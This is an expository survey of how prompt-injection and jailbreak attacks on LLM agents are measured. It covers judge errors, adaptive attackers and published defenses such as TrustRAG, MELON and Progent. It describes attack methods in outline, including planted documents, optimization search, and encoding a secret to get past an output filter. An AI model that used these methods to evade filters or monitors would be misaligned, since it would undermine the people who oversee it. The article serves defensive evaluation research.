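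The other benchmark, Agent Security Bench, counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, but it also always adds those tools to the set the agent is given. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from the full list, which still included the attacker's tools, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. This changed the test as well as the scoring, so the drop doesn't measure judge error alone. But it does show that most of the original successes depended on the benchmark choosing tools for the agent.

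Checks on actions also miss harm done only through text. If the company assistant tells an employee the wrong bank details, no tool call records the error.

### Models and people as judges

A language model can distinguish a claim that a reply supports from one that the reply rejects. How well this works depends on the question the model has to judge. Whether a reply endorses a particular bank account is fairly well defined, but whether the reply is harmful is much less so.

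*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares model judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests. Most of the answers were obtained through jailbreaks. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, many judges did little better than chance. One judge scored 45% on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on those to a larger Gemma model. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, and on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

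The error rate of about half may not apply to model judges in ordinary use, because the human labelers saw only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The labelers considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) Because the labelers saw only flagged answers, their labels can't be used to estimate how many real successes StrongREJECT missed.

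Researchers check other judges against human labelers because people can apply a definition of success directly. But human labelers are slow and expensive, and they need a definition. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers seldom give one. The labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Someone concerned with practical danger would reasonably label some of those answers harmless.

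### Three hard cases

These judges disagree in the earlier example of the company assistant. The supplier has planted a document with false bank details, and an employee asks which account to pay.

| What the assistant does | String matching | Check on actions | Person or model reading the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the planted account and warns against using it | Success | Failure | Failure |
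| Refuses to answer because the documents conflict | Failure | Failure | Sees a refusal but not its cause |
| Relies on the planted document midway but gives the right account | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The warning in the first case is a string-matching error that a careful reader can correct. Whether the other two cases count as successes depends on what the attacker wants.

A refusal is a failed attack if the supplier wants a payment, but a successful one if the attacker wants to stop staff from finding the account. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) shows that a single planted document can make a RAG system refuse a chosen question, and argues that existing safety metrics don't measure resistance to this attack. *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds that people easily mistake such refusals for the system's own limitations. The most direct way to tell the two apart is to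 ask the same question without the planted document.

If a planted document misleads an agent partway through a task but the agent answers correctly, the attacker may have gained nothing this time. The document still affected the agent's reasoning, and on the next question the agent might find no other evidence to correct the error.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, score two effects of an attack separately. They tested agents that answer multi-step questions by searching a fixed collection of web pages, into which an attacker inserts forged documents. A model judge read the agent's whole reasoning record. They define attack success rate as the share of questions on which the agent accepted forged evidence, whether or not its final answer was right. A separate "paralysis rate" is the share on which the agent refused to answer because the forgery created a contradiction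 it couldn't resolve.

The choice of rate can decide which attack looks stronger. Wang and colleagues compared AuthChain, an existing poisoning method, with their own method, which improves its attacks over several rounds. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, before the defense had been updated against either attack:

| Attack | Accepted forged evidence | Refused because of it | Total |
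|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | 55% | 8% | 63% |
| Wang and colleagues' method, round 1 | 24% | 65% | 89% |

AuthChain is more than twice as effective at getting the agent to accept a forgery, but it does worse when refusals also count as successful attacks. Few of the 65% can be refusals that would have happened anyway, because the agent answered 88% of the questions correctly when nobody attacked it.

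Such scores depend on a judge that can read a long reasoning record and identify what caused a refusal. Two people and two other models each labeled a sample of 100 records and agreed with the judge on 96 or 97. In the seven records that at least one of them disputed, the judge had underestimated the attack's influence. Agreement was good, but the sample contained 25 records for each of the judge's four labels, so it doesn't directly give the judge's error rates on the natural mix of cases.

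### How judge errors change the measured rate

The effect of a judge's errors on a success rate follows from two numbers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. (A detector's false-positive rate, which concerns harmless items that a defense flags, is a different quantity.)

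Let $a$ be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share $a$ of all attempts, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up the remaining $1-a$, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. The expected measured rate is the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

A judge's false positives and false negatives cancel only when the true attack success rate is $a = \text{FPR}/(\text{FPR}+1-\text{TPR})$. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, whose errors cancel at a true rate of 75%. A defense that works at all should bring the true rate well below 75%, so such a judge would usually make defended systems look worse than they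 are.

Using the same judge on two systems doesn't make their rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured rates are 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second:

$$0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46,\qquad 0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60.$$

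The whole difference comes from how the judge classifies each system's answers. The numbers are hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak paper in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Attacks can cause the same kind of error if they produce garbled or invented answers that a judge mistakes for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

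### Rare successes and repeated tries

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. In 10,000 attempts, the judge flags 90 of the 100 real successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures. The measured rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false.

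A judge like this also understates progress. If a better defense halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 2.88% to about 2.44%. Even with a perfect defense, the measured rate would be 2%.

In principle, testers can reverse the error by solving the formula for $a$:

$$a=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

With the numbers above, this gives $(0.0288-0.02)/(0.90-0.02)=1\%$. Lee and colleagues estimate TPR and FPR from answers that people have also labeled, and provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. The correction works if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labeled answers as in the test.

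For rare events the uncertainty can be very large. If people label 200 failed attacks and the judge wrongly flags four of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the FPR runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. Any FPR above 2.88% would make the corrected success rate negative. When $a$ is small and the test itself is large, Lee and colleagues' formula for the standard error reduces to roughly

$$\frac{1-a}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}},$$

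where $m_0$ is the number of failed attacks that people labeled. With 200 labels, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the rate being measured. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 25,000. The error also grows as the gap between TPR and FPR shrinks, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that with a weak judge, the correction can even reverse a comparison between two models.

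It often takes less work to have people read every attempt that the judge flags. In the example, they would read 288 of the 10,000 answers and confirm the 90 real successes, a rate of 0.9%. They would not find the ten successes that the judge missed.

Repeated tries make false positives much worse. Suppose that an attack never works and the testers try it 50 times on each scenario, counting the scenario as broken if the judge flags any attempt (ASR@50). With an FPR of 2% and independent errors, the expected result is

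$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%.$$

A judge's errors are rarely independent, because it tends to misjudge similar answers in the same way. If the errors are concentrated in a few scenarios, the false rate will be lower than 64%. But some attacks make far more than 50 tries. Best-of-N makes thousands, which gives it many chances to produce an answer that the judge wrongly flags. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

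### One defense, two verdicts

A judge's errors can also change how effective a defense appears, because defenses change how a system writes. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested this by saving four answers to every question, one for each combination of planted passages (present or absent) and defense (on or off). The attacker's target answer, the model and its settings were the same for all four.

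Let $r$ be the share of answers that the judge counts as giving the attacker's target. The subscript $c$ stands for a clean collection and $p$ for a poisoned one, while 0 and 1 stand for no defense and defense. The poisoned answers then give two opposite counts. $P$ is the share of questions on which the defense removed the target answer, and $J$ is the share on which it introduced one that hadn't been there. The net reduction is

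$$N=P-J=r_{p0}-r_{p1}.$$

The clean answers show whether the defense makes the target more common even when nobody attacks:

$$H=r_{c1}-r_{c0}.$$

Dahal and Xiong also compute $\Gamma=N+H$, which measures how much the defense shrinks the gap between poisoned and clean results. They warn against using it alone, because a defense can shrink the gap by making the clean answers worse.

The experiments used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with planted passages made with PoisonedRAG. The main model, Llama-3-8B, read five retrieved passages per question. The experiments tested adapted versions of two published defenses, TrustRAG and KeywordAgg. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and has the model resolve conflicts between the rest and its own knowledge, while KeywordAgg answers from separate passages and combines the results. The comparison was a simple prompt telling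 the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence.

By string matching, TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20 others on HotpotQA with one planted passage. The total stayed at 60 out of 100, so $N=0$. On the clean collection, the number of answers containing the target rose from 17 to 29, so $H=12$ percentage points and $\Gamma$ was also 12. By this measure, TrustRAG had no net effect on the attack and made the clean answers worse. Yet $\Gamma$ alone would have looked like an improvement, and counting only prevented attacks would have given 20 successes.

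Dahal and Xiong then gave the same answers to a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, and asked whether each one endorsed the target. The table shows the number of target answers out of 100, without and with each defense, when the attacker had planted one passage per question:

| Questions and defense | String matching | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 → 60 | 35 → 11 |
| HotpotQA, KeywordAgg | 60 → 60 | 35 → 34 |
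| HotpotQA, cautionary prompt | 60 → 72 | 35 → 61 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 64 → 46 | 42 → 7 |
| Natural Questions, KeywordAgg | 64 → 42 | 42 → 20 |
| Natural Questions, cautionary prompt | 64 → 70 | 42 → 55 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG appears useless when measured by string matching but is clearly the best defense when measured by the model judge. On Natural Questions, KeywordAgg is slightly ahead of TrustRAG by string matching but well behind it by the model judge. The cautionary prompt made results worse by both measures.

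The model judge also gave the label "uncertain" to 9 HotpotQA answers from the undefended system and 10 from TrustRAG. Even if all 10 from TrustRAG counted as successful attacks and none of the other 9 did, the count would still have fallen from 35 to 21.

People then read the 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers in which string matching had found a change. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, TrustRAG's answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. The net improvement in these pairs was therefore 10 answers, whereas string matching had shown none. The model judge's labels showed a larger improvement of 24 answers. Much of that must come from pairs that the readers didn't check or from the judge's errors. In 40 of the unchecked pairs, the target appeared both with and without the defense, but the defended answer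 may have mentioned it only to reject it.

The length of TrustRAG's answers helps explain the mismatch. Its median answer to a separate set of ordinary questions was about 170 words, long enough to mention a claim without accepting it. Length also affected KeywordAgg's score. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final answers, and string matching found the target in 23 of 100. When they recovered the full text, the count rose to 60.

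With five planted passages per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG helped a great deal by both judges' counts. By string matching, it prevented 65 target answers and introduced one, reducing the total from 96 to 32. The model judge's count fell from 77 to 9. The choice of judge therefore mattered most when legitimate passages remained for the model to weigh against a single planted one.

The model judge is also imperfect. In a blind check, it had to decide whether each of 100 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, endorsed the target. It gave a definite verdict on 69, and 64 of those matched the human label. It was uncertain about 26, and the other five had no target to judge. The authors wrote the human labels themselves. The experiments are also small, with groups of ten questions sharing planted passages, and the defenses are adaptations that may not perform exactly like the originals.

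Dahal and Xiong could not establish whether TrustRAG's answers remained useful. They tested it without an attack on 200 questions from each set, but the model judge could not determine whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of the HotpotQA questions and 139 of the others. Some of the drop in endorsed target answers may therefore come from vague answers that endorse neither the target answer nor the correct one.

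## What makes an attacker adaptive

Even a perfect judge can only record how a system handled the attacks that were tried. In most published tests, those attacks come from a list that predates the defense. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack generation, points out that such a list measures resistance to a fixed sample of attacks, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else.

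### Learning from replies and knowing the defense

Suppose the company adds a filter that inspects documents before its assistant reads them, and that the supplier can now see the assistant's replies. The supplier has several options:

| What the supplier does | Learns from this assistant's replies? | Uses knowledge of the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Plants documents from a fixed list | No | No |
| Plants a document that worked on another company's assistant | No | No |
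| Runs a standard optimization program with its usual settings | Only if the program can query the assistant | No |
| Rewrites the document after each failure | Yes | No |
| Studies the filter and writes a document to get past it | Not necessarily | Yes |

An attack is static if it uses a fixed list of prompts or reuses an existing document, even one that someone tailored to another system. Attackers are adaptive if they rewrite the text after it fails or design it to get past the target's filter. Researchers disagree about whether running a standard optimization program is also adaptive. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, count any attacker who observes the deployed agent and revises the planted text, so such a program qualifies if it gets that feedback. Nasr and colleagues also require the attacker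 to change strategy to counter the particular defense and to put considerable resources into doing so. They criticize papers that only run a general-purpose optimizer with few resources.

The word "adaptive" covers both learning from feedback and knowing the design, and a test can include just one. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, uses only feedback. It starts with an injection already on the page. If that fails, one model analyzes the failure, another revises the text, and the test resets the environment before the next attempt.

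Repetition is different again. An attacker who sends the same text 25 times gets 25 chances but learns nothing from them.

Attacks also succeed much less often when they are replayed on a different model. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed each of 62 successful attack sequences three times against each of three models. The sequences worked in 67% of replays on the model they were developed against but in only 12% on the other two. Transfer rates also varied between models. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A test that relies on attacks developed against other models can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

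### Secrecy and access

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should have to be secret, because people can replace a leaked key in minutes but not a leaked design. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to AI defenses, and He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the defense except secret credentials.

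MELON, a defense that depends on secrecy, runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarize the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from planted text, so MELON raises an alarm. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. On a Llama-3.3-70B agent, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. An automated search given no information about MELON reached 76%, because it happened to find texts that triggered the action only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search information about how MELON works, the rate rose to 95%. Feedback accounted for most of the increase over the fixed attack, and knowledge of the design added 19 points.

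What an attacker can observe is a separate matter from what the attacker knows about the design. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With full access, or white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how small changes to the input would change the output.
- With output scores, the attacker can send inputs and see the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs, but nothing inside the model.
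- With text only, the attacker sees just the final answer.

Testers often grant more access than a real attacker would have. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, for instance, their search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, and the supplier would be unlikely to get either. A defense that survives an attacker with this access should also survive one who sees less, but a high attack success rate may overstate what the supplier could do.

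More access doesn't automatically produce a better attack, either. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) contrasts language models with the image classifiers that earlier security research studied. An attacker could adjust an image in tiny steps toward a goal defined by an exact formula, and automated attacks reliably found worse cases than people did. With language models, an attacker has to change text in whole words, a goal such as "harmful" has no formula, and there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Language model testers therefore have no standard attack they can trust to find the worst case.

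### Twelve defenses under attack

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked twelve defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Three change the prompt, three train the model, four are filters, and two use a hidden check, as MELON does.

All of their attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the most promising candidates and revising them. The four families differ in who or what makes the revisions:

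- Gradient methods use the model's parameters to choose replacement words.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks, using the scores as rewards.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite earlier attempts while another model grades the results. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers revise by hand. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

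The researchers ran only the attacks they expected to work against each defense. AgentDojo's fixed attack had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and the search raised them above 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The search reached at least 90% against three of the four filters and 71% against the other, PIGuard. StruQ, another training method, and Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden check, failed in every case tested. Attacks on the two defenses aimed at jailbreaks had success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

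The detailed results for agents are less uniform. This table shows success rates over 80 AgentDojo scenarios for two of the four models tested:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
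| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so testing it there could not show whether any of these defenses helped. The 1% for Spotlighting comes from an agent that ran on MetaSecAlign, where the rate was only 5% even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack.

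On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses offer no robustness beyond that of the undefended model, but this fits the other three models better than GPT-5 Mini. They ran the search only once per scenario, say that its results vary considerably between runs, and expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini more often. Still, a 28-point drop is large for 80 scenarios and may reflect some real protection against an attacker with this budget.

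Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing defenses, and their warning applies to all these rates because the twelve defenses were tested with different benchmarks, families of attack and levels of access. Even where the setup was the same, a filter may have looked stronger because it blocked more inputs of every kind, including harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defense.

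The twelve also don't include defenses that fix a plan before the agent reads any outside text. The researchers skipped these because planted text can't change such a plan, so the attack would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that these defenses suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust prompts, training and filters that have been evaluated only with static tests, but it provides little evidence about defenses that separate planning from outside text.

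An adaptive attacker can also exploit flaws in the judge, because an optimizer improves only what the judge measures. While training an attack on StruQ, Nasr and colleagues found that repeating a phrase many times earned a high score without showing anything about the defense. They therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### People and automated search

The human contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while for each of the 29, at least one participant succeeded. The participants did not know which defenses, if any, they faced, but they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

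This compares one search run with the combined efforts of a crowd, usually several hundred people per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result shows that automated search missed weaknesses that people could find, but it doesn't show that a typical skilled person would beat the search.

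The contest's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. In one Slack scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded against the same model with the PromptGuard filter. The filter is very unlikely to have made attacks that much easier. The difference more likely reflects who entered each challenge and what they had already learned, so the share of scenarios that anyone broke is more informative here.

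### Attacks tailored to one model

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). Its staff tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor did. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

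Setting some tasks aside for testing matters because an attack tuned on one task may work only on that task. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, so they exploited something about the model rather than details of the office tasks. The experiment tested one model that is now two years old, and the 81% no longer describes current systems. But it shows that a low score on old attacks can reveal little about new ones.

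CAISI also measured the effect of repetition by trying each attack 25 times for five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every case had a 57% chance of success per attempt, 25 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in practically all of them. The attacks must have failed nearly every time in about a fifth of the cases, as in the mixtures of easy and hard scenarios described earlier.

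The 57% average across goals also hid differences in harm. The malicious program ran often, while an attack that copied and deleted the user's largest files rarely succeeded.

### Fifteen rounds of learning

Jain and colleagues tested newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, such as getting the defender to reveal a password or to approve a paper on false authority. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see all the earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each time. The 945 contests gave these results:

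| Defender | Broken in round one | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract on the ICML 2026 site gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the same number of contests, so the scoring may have changed between versions.

Repeated attempts alone could explain the whole increase, so it doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. Opus had no first-round failures in 315 contests, which puts the upper Wilson limit on its first-round failure rate at 1.2%. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would break about 17% of contests, more than the observed 7.9%.

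A separate experiment tested the value of feedback on three scenarios, giving each attacker 15 attempts per contest. An attacker who could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one without that history succeeded in none of 36. This is unusually direct evidence that feedback helps, but it covers only three scenarios. The wider benchmark is also biased toward attacks that take several rounds, since its designers revised scenarios partly to let such attacks succeed. The gap between one round and fifteen may be smaller on tasks that were not chosen this way.

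Jain and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. When they then gave the attacker instructions tailored to a defender with a memory, the rate fell to 15%. Tailoring an attack to a defense badly can weaken the attack, so the label "adaptive" doesn't guarantee a strong test.

The results also depended on which model attacked. For each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful texts as the best attacker alone, although they used three times as many contests. Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses as defenders, which the averages conceal. Opus gave away a protected password in 9 of 15 contests, while each of the other models did so once. Gemini accepted false authority in 8 of 15 contests in a scenario where the others never did.

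### Fixed and feedback-driven attacks in PIArena

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, compared eight defenses under the same conditions, which the twelve-defense study did not attempt. They used 13 datasets for tasks such as answering questions and summarizing reports, with the small open model Qwen3-4B. Their adaptive attack first rewrites the planted text in ten different styles. If none works, it revises according to the response, making the text less conspicuous if the defense detected it and more forceful if the model ignored it. These are the average success rates:

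| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 92% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% |

PISanitizer, which tries to remove injected instructions from the text, ranked second of eight defenses against the fixed attack and sixth against the adaptive one. A buyer who tested only with the fixed attack would have chosen it over SecAlign++, which was much harder to break. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but it scored 15% on ordinary tasks, compared with 74% for the undefended model.

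The adaptive attack also had many more tries than the fixed one, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The adaptive attack stops at the first answer that the judge marks as a success, so more tries give the judge more chances to mark a failure as a success. The judge was right on 98 of 100 samples that the researchers checked by hand. Errors at that rate can't explain a rise from 4% to 86%, but they could account for part of the 21% for SecAlign++.

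A defense can fail on a new test even when the attacker doesn't adapt. PISanitizer reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 42% to 7%, but it didn't carry over to the different kind of text in WASP, a test built from web pages, where fixed attacks succeeded 37% of the time without it and 38% with it.

An attacker can also change the goal instead of the wording. Geng and colleagues planted false claims in documents used to answer questions. Because such claims contain no instructions, a defense that looks for commands has little to detect. The claims misled the undefended model 81% of the time, and at least 58% of the time with six of the eight defenses.

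### The attacker's own ability

An automated attack is limited by the model that writes it. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds injection tests out of existing agent benchmarks, reports a success rate of only 29% when a GPT model wrote the attacks, because the model often refused to write them. Testers who used only that attacker could mistake its refusals for the strength of a defense. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested a range of attacker models, up to Gemini 4 Argon, and found that the same defenders were less resistant to more capable attackers. A published success rate can therefore go out of date even if the defended system stays the same.

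Defenders have also improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* tests an adaptive attack on the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used. With at most 25 queries per scenario, the attack broke Gemini Flash 3.6, with Google's external protections, in 6 of the 80. Nasr and colleagues' search attack had broken undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 80, needing no more than 13 queries in half of them. The smaller query budget therefore can't explain the whole difference. However, the attackers also differed, and the two experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

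The same test compared the new attack, which broke 6 scenarios, with an existing one, which broke 2. Even if the 6 include both of those 2, equally good attacks would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eight.

### An output filter with no recorded leaks

Some defenses have survived adaptive tests. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets, such as an access token, in a model's instructions. An automated attacker played the user and tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and building on the most successful ones. Defenses that relied on the model to protect itself gave way after 49 to 277 rounds. A filter that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions had no recorded leaks in 500 rounds, and the researchers report the same result for 15,000 attacks in total.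 (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

However, the filter and the judge used nearly the same test. Both searched the reply for exact pieces of the hidden instructions, so the filter should already have blocked any reply that the judge would have counted as a leak. If the model had encoded a password or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let the reply through and the judge would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both miss such replies. Rando and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a defense can score almost perfectly if it resembles the judge.

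The attacker was also unlikely to find this weakness. It used the judge's scores to choose which messages to develop, and an attack that produced an encoded secret would have scored zero. The 15,000 attacks are good evidence that the filter blocks exact copies, but almost no evidence about whether a determined user could get the secrets out.

The comparison without the filter is also less clear than the headline result. A system with all the other defenses combined leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its highest leak score was 0.10. One complete secret would have scored 0.30, so by this measure the other defenses also kept every secret from leaking in full. The researchers, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, still conclude that application code must enforce security because the model can't. That may well be right, but this experiment offers limited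 support for it.

### Rules outside the model

Rules enforced outside the model, such as Progent's, give the attacker a different problem, because persuading the agent isn't enough. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argued that researchers had tested this type of defense mainly with static attacks, just as they had tested filters before those failed. Their proposed protocol gives the attacker knowledge of the rules and includes four kinds of attack:

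- optimizing the planted text against the deployed monitor;
- making untrusted text appear to come from a trusted source;
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action;
- looking for side channels, which leak information indirectly, for instance through error messages.

Testers would also report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much work the monitor adds.

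In a limited first run, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. They wrote one adaptive attack by hand against the language model that drafts and updates Progent's permissions. The planted text described the harmful action as routine and already approved.

| Environment | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
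|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its gentler wording, meant to persuade the model that drafts the permissions, also made the agent less likely to obey. Three runs gave similar results, but all used the same tasks, so they are weak evidence about other tasks. The office environment adds nothing to the comparison because the small model ignored every injection there even without a defense.

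This attacker knew the defense but didn't learn from failures, the reverse of the attacker in the 15-round contests. Narisetty and colleagues say the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense, but the rate agrees with the 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's own developers measured with their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o.

A more natural way to attack such rules is to use actions they permit. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the user's task already requires every tool the attack needs. In those cases, an attack can get past Progent's list of allowed tools without better wording, although Progent's limits on arguments may still help. Narisetty and colleagues say the next experiment should test attacks that use only authorized actions.

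*INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL, another system that enforces rules outside the model, on agents that run commands on a computer. It tested each defense with five models, using 200 cases for each combination. Nine of the ten results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defense. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which may have lost some of the originals' protection. Even so, an approach that succeeds with AgentDojo's narrow tools may not work where one tool can do almost anything.

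### A model trained to resist adaptive attacks

He et al. argue that most defenses fail because they check whether a text looks like an attack, and an attacker can always change how a text looks. The attacker can't change the user's request, so He et al.'s method, RETA, trains an agent to explain, before each action, whether the action follows from that request. The training examples come from an attacker model that earns one reward for success and another for using strategies that earlier examples don't cover. Without the second reward, the model tends to repeat whatever worked first.

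Six automated attacks that revise their text in response to the agent's behavior had an average success rate against RETA of 2.9% on one small model and 3.8% on another, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without a defense. The most effective attack succeeded 7.5% of the time. Both the varied examples and the reasoning used in training seem to matter, since that attack's success rate was 50% after training on fixed attacks alone and 17.5% after adding the varied examples without the reasoning.

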